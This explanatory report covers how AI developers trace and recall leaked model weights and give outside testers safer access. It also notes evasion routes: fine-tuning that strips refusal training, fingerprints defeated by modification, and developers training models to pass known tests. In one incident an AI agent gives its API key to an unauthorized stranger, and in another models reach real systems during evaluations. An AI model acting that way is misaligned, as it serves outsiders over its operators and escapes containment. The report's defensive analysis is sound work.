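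Because training a separate model for each customer would be far too expensive, Liu and colleagues trained 64 small changes to the weights, four for each of 16 positions in a code. The developer makes a customer's copy by adding one change per position. This takes no further training and allows more than 4 billion codes. Each change makes the router choose a particular expert when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The developer can read the code by watching which experts the router chooses, or by subtracting the original weights from the leaked ones and seeing which changes are left.

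Every unaltered copy was traced correctly, even with 10,000 customers. The marked models kept an average of about 97% of the originals' accuracy on four tests, but one model's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 67.4% to 62.7%, which a customer might notice.

The results against collusion were more limited. Liu and colleagues could identify someone in a group of 100 colluders, but only when all 100 customers were colluding, so any accusation would have been correct. With 10,000 customers and the standard code, they could identify groups of up to five. That would still cover most plausible conspiracies, since each additional person might refuse or talk. They tested only plain averaging of the copies, which leaves a weakened trace of every colluder's code. Other ways of combining copies might be harder to trace.

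### Do the marks survive?

People usually modify leaked models. Within weeks of the Miqu leak, users had converted the quantized file back to 16 bits, fine-tuned it and merged it with other models. Mensch said the leaked copy had a watermark, but nobody has published a test of whether it survived in the modified versions.

Quantization seems to be the easiest change for a mark to withstand, because the rounding errors largely cancel out when the mark is spread over many weights. Liu and colleagues compared weights and recovered every code from models cut to 3 bits per weight. At 2 bits, they recovered every code with two of the three quantization methods. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also found that its secret answers still worked after quantization.

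Marks in a model's ordinary writing are more fragile. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a detector can find without a secret prompt. A detector set to falsely flag 1% of unmarked texts recognized 96% of texts from the unaltered model and 75% of texts from the model after 8-bit quantization.

Fine-tuning damages some marks more than others. When Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 pairs into a model and then trained it on Alpaca's instructions, 77% of the pairs survived. With 8,192 pairs, just over 60% survived, which is still enough because a developer needs only some of the answers to be right. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, most but not all of the models kept their marks. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the positions in their codes, but they had fine-tuned for only 300 steps, with two examples per step. Someone building a serious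 product on a leaked model would probably train it for much longer.

Merging is harder for a mark to survive because it dilutes the mark with weights from an unmarked model. *MarkTune*'s detector recognized only 58% of texts after an equal merge. Results for other methods conflict. *CTCC* (2025) found that ProFLingo, an older method, held up fairly well, but *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) found that it gave unstable results and that a competing method, TRAP, did no better than chance. The two papers merged different models, which may explain the disagreement. The method proposed in the second paper got a perfect score in that paper's merging test.

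ProFLingo and TRAP would not help identify a leaker anyway. Both use prompts that already draw an unusual response from a model, and every recipient's copy gives the same response. They can show that a service is running Mistral's model, but not which customer's copy it is running.

Nearly all these figures come from the methods' inventors, who mostly test changes that users make for reasons other than avoiding detection, such as saving memory. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) looked instead at people trying to avoid detection, and found that they could defeat some marks with little loss of quality. A recipient fingerprint is therefore most likely to catch someone who doesn't know or care about it, such as an enthusiastic employee who uploads the file unchanged.

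### What happened with film screeners

Hollywood studios have marked individual copies for much longer than AI developers have. Before the Oscars, they send voters copies of competing films, called screeners, often while the films are still in cinemas. In 2003 the studios tried to stop sending screeners because so many ended up online. They then agreed to send marked videocassettes to Academy voters only, until a federal judge suspended the ban that December, according to TV Technology's *Oscar screener of top movie found on Internet*.

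Within weeks, a copy of the film *Something's Gotta Give* was online. Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet* reported that visible and hidden markings identified it as the tape sent to the actor Carmine Caridi. Caridi admitted to the FBI that he had passed screeners to Russell Sprague, a man in Illinois, in breach of a signed agreement. The Academy expelled Caridi, and federal authorities arrested Sprague and charged him with copyright violations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap*. Two studios sued both men. Caridi didn't respond to Warner Bros.' suit, and the court ordered him to pay the company, according to Digimarc's *Oscars Academy member fined for screener piracy*.

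The mark identified only Caridi, who had received the tape. Investigators found Sprague because Caridi talked. An AI developer that traces a file to a customer will usually know only who received it, and it can't send the FBI to question the customer's staff.

One successful trace also did little to reduce the number of leaks. Blogcritics' *Leaky Screeners* quotes results from the programmer and writer Andy Baio, who checked 22 films likely to be nominated that year and found that screeners of all but one were already online, ten of them for more than a month. This is not surprising, since the Academy alone had 5,803 eligible voters.

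Baio repeated the count every year. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, screeners of about half the nominated films leaked in the decade before 2022, but by 2021 the share had fallen below 10%. TorrentFreak attributes the decline mainly to streaming, not watermarks. Once a film is on Netflix, pirates can make a high-quality copy and don't need a screener. In early 2022, high-quality copies of 88% of the nominated films were already online. An AI model that its developer never releases has no such substitute, so leaks of these models may not decline in the same way.

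Marking copies also doesn't prevent careless leaks. In 2025, several unreleased films appeared on pirate sites, at least one with its screener watermark intact. TorrentFreak's *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders* found that people in the film business had put them on the video site Vimeo, where anyone could watch them. One account belonged to an Italian post-production company and held more than 1,000 videos, which the company may have thought were private. The account name shows where the films came from, but not which employee uploaded them or who copied them to the pirate sites.

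### Meta's notice to GitHub

To take back a leaked model, a developer has to get people to delete their copies, even if the leaker has been identified. The usual first step is to write to the websites that host the copies.

On March 20, 2023, 17 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice through a company called OpSec Online. Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, Presser's repository with the download script, and said that all or most of the copies made by other users, known as forks, also infringed its rights. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, including Presser's.

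The repositories Meta had complained about were copies of a page that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub could not remove the weights themselves, which were in a storage service, in the torrent and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them.

The removal did not last either. US law lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice, after which the host generally restores it unless the copyright owner goes to court. A March 31 draft reply to Meta's notice, apparently written by a chatbot on request, argued that nobody can own LLaMA because it learned mostly from public-domain text. This confuses public-domain text, which nobody owns, with text that anyone can read but someone still owns, which makes up most of the internet. The draft also made the better argument that the weights are the product of a mathematical procedure rather than creative expression.

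Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarizing a *Business Insider* report, says that the affected user filed a counter-notice denying that copyright protected the material, that GitHub restored the material, and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action at the time. It is unclear how closely the filed counter-notice followed the draft.

A takedown notice can still be worth sending. It makes a leaked model harder to find for people who wouldn't search for a torrent, and it warns businesses that the developer objects.

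Cancelling a credential is much simpler. OpenAI ended public access to Sora, and Anthropic cut off the contractors using Mythos, without having to find every user or persuade a website to help.

### What the law offers

A developer's clearest claim is usually for breach of contract against a recipient who promised not to share the model. That claim doesn't depend on whether the law treats weights as property. If the recipient is a business customer, the developer may only need to prove whose copy leaked, so a recipient fingerprint would be very useful. But strangers who download the file have made no such promise. Damages are also hard to estimate for a model that was not yet on sale, and an individual researcher would struggle to pay them.

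Trade-secret law can also apply to someone who never signed anything but knew, or should have known, that the material came from a breach of confidence. In the United States, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Mistral would have had some trouble showing this for Miqu, because its chief executive described the model as "distributed quite openly". Meta would have had to defend how it approved LLaMA applicants. Once a leaked file has been on public sites for long enough, a court may decide that it is no longer a trade secret, although the developer can still pursue the person who leaked it.

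Copyright would be the most useful right for a recall, because it applies to people who have no contract with the developer and lets the developer send notices like Meta's without going to court first. Whether it covers weights is disputed. US copyright protects human expression, and no person chooses the individual numbers in a model. A developer can answer that people selected the training data, designed the model and decided how to train it. A model's program code has a much stronger claim to protection, but a leaker can leave it out. The copyright argument is also awkward for AI companies to make. Plagiarism Today notes the irony of Meta using copyright to protect a model it had trained on other people's copyrighted works without permission.

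When only access leaks, nobody has copied the model, but the developer can still sue for breach of contract if a recipient shared a key. People who knowingly use someone else's credentials may also be committing a crime under computer-misuse laws.

In the film case, the mark was followed by a criminal charge, two lawsuits and an expulsion. Reporters covering the LLaMA, Miqu and Sora leaks mentioned no lawsuit or charge against a leaker, though they might not have learned of a private settlement or a sealed case. Developers have reasons to avoid court even when they know whom to sue. A trial would reveal how they vetted recipients and protected the model, and Mistral might have had to sue a customer.

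## How can outsiders test models with less risk of a leak?

The obvious precaution is to give testers access keys, which the developer can cancel, instead of the model file, which it can't take back. That would have prevented the leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and the Stable Diffusion models. It would also have ruled out some of the research Meta had in mind when it shared LLaMA, because some tests require more than sending a model questions.

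### What questions and answers miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving testers deeper access. In the paper's terms, a tester with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester see the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes an input) and fine-tune the model.

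Black-box tests can show that a model does something harmful, but not that it never does, because nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through an API, a tester can compare its answers to liberals and conservatives, but even a thousand matching pairs don't rule out a mismatch in the next one. A tester who can see the model's activations can train a classifier, a small program that predicts the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the activations probably don't contain that information and the model can't adjust its answers to it. This is stronger evidence, though a better classifier might succeed.

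Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of that training. A tester who can fine-tune the model can find out what it would do for someone with a leaked copy.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit requires at least black-box access. This access lets testers see how the system behaves in practice, while the developer avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when testers need deeper access.

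Casper and colleagues propose that developers keep their weights and give testers "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. This is a form of structured access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes as controlled access through interfaces that allow more testing while guarding against misuse. The paper cites earlier work on the idea by Shevlane (2022) and by Bucknall and Trager (2023).

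### Five ways to give access

A tester who receives the weights has the most freedom. They can fine-tune the model, study its internals, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. The developer pays almost nothing, though the tester needs suitable hardware. But the whole file can leak, and a recipient fingerprint would at best show whose copy it was. Researchers who study language models in general can avoid this risk by using a model whose weights are already public. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model. But testing an open model can't establish whether a particular unreleased model is safe.

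A developer can also install the weights on a partner's machines, where most users reach the model through the partner's server and only a few administrators can copy the weights. The partner keeps its data private, but the developer loses its usage logs and has to trust those administrators. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights recommended keeping all copies in a small number of closely monitored systems, and every such partner adds another system to monitor. These copies are also easy to overlook. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit of a company's main product can miss riskier versions elsewhere, including custom weights in a customer's data center.

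Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from its owner, could reduce the risk on a partner's machines. But Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time.

Testers with ordinary API access can look for harmful answers and measure the model's abilities. They can leak their credentials and whatever the model produces, but not the weights. This is the cheapest option for a developer that already runs an API. But the developer can see every test, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

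A developer can extend an API to give testers some information about the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was according to the model. Log-probabilities make measurements more precise, but testers can also use them to work out details of the model's architecture. Other internal data could reveal the weights. If the API shows that an activation of 2, multiplied by a hidden weight, gives 0.6, the tester can divide to find that the weight is 0.3. With enough such pairs of values, someone could reconstruct part of the model without downloading it.

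Casper and colleagues describe a way to give testers flexibility without showing them the real model. The tester gets full access to a mock version, uses it to write a test, and submits the test for the developer to run on the real model. The developer has to build the mock version and make sure that the results don't reveal too much. Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for settling disputes over whether a test is safe, because otherwise the developer could reject any test it didn't like.

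The fourth option is a secure environment run by the developer. Testers log in to an isolated computer, run their own programs on the model, and take out only results that the developer has checked. If the system let out 10 megabytes of results a day, smuggling out a file the size of Miqu would take about 12 years. Testers could still photograph the screen or remember what they saw. The developer has to provide the computing power and check the results, and the testers have to wait for those checks.

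When testers work on the developer's premises, they can also use internal tools, read documents and interview employees. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Weights are easier to protect on site, but the visitors learn more about how the company builds its models. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry this knowledge from one to another. However, Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

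On-site testing is also expensive because visitors need desks, equipment and staff to help them. Few outsiders can spend months at a company's office. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact and standard terms so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that outsiders can see a lot under such an arrangement but may be able to publish little. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices. METR's task from August 12 to October 29 was to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held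 around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also let METR use its models for free for the work.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's report, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

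The agreement did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In November, the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

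In September, Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of reliance on private judgment in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that it is too early to focus on having outsiders verify companies' claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More experts need to see the evidence if there is no agreement yet on what it means.

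Deep access doesn't always lead to such heavy redaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026, METR had access to internal models and their raw chains of thought at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions. METR was studying the risk of models misbehaving inside the companies, and information about that is probably less useful to a competitor than details of how a company speeds up its research.

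Developers can sometimes publish a less detailed version of sensitive evidence instead of removing it. Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft section of its August risk report. The Next Web reported that the review criticized the company for redacting an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published this criticism.

### Who gets left out

Testing on site or in a secure environment can make leaks less likely, but it also gives developers more control over who tests their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer could get. A few had earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts. These evaluators depended on the developer's goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding, so they had a reason to avoid offending it.

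In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had just promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff had close friends at AI companies and that it shared a research center with some of those companies' employees.

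METR published its disagreement with Anthropic seven weeks later, which is some evidence of its independence. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could refuse to invite it back, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

A developer that chooses testers for their discretion may also, unintentionally, choose people who share its views. The Sora protesters would be poor candidates for a second program, but a developer that excluded everyone with similar complaints would hear less about the program's faults. Common rules for choosing evaluators could help. Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditing, where auditors must meet common standards and the law restricts conflicts of interest.

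Giving more testers access also creates risks. Testers often receive models with fewer safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. A tester who studies the filters that block harmful requests also learns how to get past them. With a model like Claude Mythos, one careless or dishonest tester could do more damage than the whole group of Sora artists did.

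Charnock and colleagues therefore match the level of access to the model being tested. They think black-box access with little background information may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A large increase in ability might call for some access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. They would consider white-box access and full information when a model is far more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to release it depends on the tests.

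This scheme requires the deepest access for the models whose leak would do the most harm. That makes sense only if testers can't take the weights away, so a developer would have to have them work in a secure environment or on site. For less dangerous models, developers can admit many more people, including critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that most evaluators get no special access, which suggests that developers could admit more outsiders to test these models.

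A short testing period leaves less time for a leak, but also little time to design a new test or check a surprising result. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer can give testers several weeks without taking much more risk if each of them has only the access they need.

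### Credentials that are harder to misuse

METR (2026) reported in a security update that an attacker had stolen one of its API keys. A researcher had put a web application on a personal cloud server in March 2026, and a flaw in the application had silently turned off its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an AI agent running there for its API key, and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits. The key worked only for public models, so no restricted model leaked, but a key for an unreleased model would have been just as easy to copy.

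METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often cause strange errors. It received the credits for free, so nobody saw a growing bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. A limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the loss to about $42,000, but it could have interrupted METR's larger tests. A fixed limit therefore works better for an artist or a small research team.

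Usage limits also protect well against distillation, which needs a great many answers. At 1,000 requests a day, collecting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of gathering would take almost 44 years with one credential. The limits are much less effective against someone who wants one working exploit, which may take only one night. Similarly, alerts can reveal a reseller with hundreds of customers, but the Discord group that used Mythos to make websites might have looked like any other tester.

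A developer can tie each tester's credential to one person and one device, so that a stranger who copies it can't use it from another computer. METR's own systems accept most logins only from approved devices and check that every request to a model is authorized, according to its February post on protecting confidential information (METR, 2026). A tester could still forward strangers' requests through the approved device, as the Sora page forwarded its visitors' requests, but a low usage limit would reduce how many got through.

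Credentials should also expire when the work ends. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that shut off automatically, a common practice in other industries. If a tester's assignment lasts two weeks, a login leaked in the third week no longer works, even if nobody remembered to close the account. After the theft, METR shortened the life of its credentials and added spending alerts where it could.

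Partners can limit how many people use a model. At METR, only researchers working on a model's evaluation can use it or see its answers, and everyone refers to it by a codename, such as "playful-panda". If each of 50 partners had three users instead of 20, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 63% to 14%, assuming the same 0.1% chance per person as before. But the partner's other experts couldn't help with the tests.

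Contractors need the same limits as partners. A server that checks which models each person may use, not just whether their key is valid, would have blocked the contractors who reached Mythos, unless the flaw they exploited also affected that check. Developers can also route contractors' requests through the filters and logs they use for customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

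In August, Anthropic also set rules for organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests after its models reached real systems during evaluations, and resumed them under these rules. Testers must normally isolate the model from the internet, keep API keys outside the test environment, and monitor the model as it works. The rules are meant to contain the model, but keeping the keys elsewhere also guards against thefts like METR's, because an agent can't reveal a key it can't access.

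Close monitoring can put off customers with confidential data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), an article on the security news site SecurityWeek, describes a possible compromise. Anthropic's new system for businesses checks automatically for misuse without retaining the customer's data. If customers trust it, fewer may insist on having the model's weights. But a developer that keeps no records will have more trouble tracing a leak afterward.

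All these measures cost money, which small groups may not have. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security and plans to add a full-time security engineer. An academic with two graduate students can't hire security staff, so a developer that wants to include them has to provide the secure environment itself.

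### Fair terms for testers

During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some answers from non-public models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR took the database offline and paid the researcher a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any private data. A researcher who feared a lawsuit might have kept quiet, leaving the flaw open longer.

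In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise can exclude anyone who publishes a key or shares a model. It would mainly help people outside access programs, who have no contract that allows them to look for dangerous behavior.

Testers also need somewhere to take complaints about the program itself. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists a bug bounty program, an email address for safety problems, informal contact with researchers, and three whistleblowing channels for employees. Neither the bug bounty nor the whistleblowing channels would cover an outside artist who feels exploited. A named person outside the team that runs the program could handle such complaints, and testers would be more likely to come forward if they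 could not lose their access for complaining.

Paying testers is simplest when their work mainly benefits the developer, as with red teamers and artists who supply material for advertising. Paying independent evaluators can create a conflict of interest. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but smaller groups may not be able to work for free. A developer could pay them a fixed amount in advance, regardless of what they find, or contribute to a fund that someone else manages.

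Testers should also know in advance what they may publish. A fair contract could let the developer delay publication of security flaws until it has fixed them, and of trade secrets for longer, but not of unflattering videos or unwelcome opinions. METR's right to disclose when redactions matter would be useful in other contracts. Clear rules help the developer, because testers who can criticize a program openly have less reason to protest by giving the public access to the model.

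It is uncertain whether these terms reduce leaks, but they are reasonable even if they don't. The insider-risk studies that link better treatment to less misbehavior are very small and cover employees rather than outside testers. In the Sora program, most artists did not join the protest, and one who thought the terms were fair criticized it. That fits the idea that perceived unfairness leads to leaks, but the protesters may also have had different politics from the others. Better terms would probably have done little to stop the Discord group, whose members reportedly just wanted to try new models.

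It would be difficult to test directly whether fair terms reduce leaks, because leaks are rare. Suppose fair terms cut each recipient's chance of leaking in half, from 0.1% to 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 47,000 recipients on fair terms and another 47,000 on the old ones. No known early-access program is nearly that large. Developers could learn more quickly from smaller, more common problems, such as shared passwords, lost keys and late reports of mistakes. METR already logs its slips and near-misses, and it recognizes staff who handle secrets carefully.
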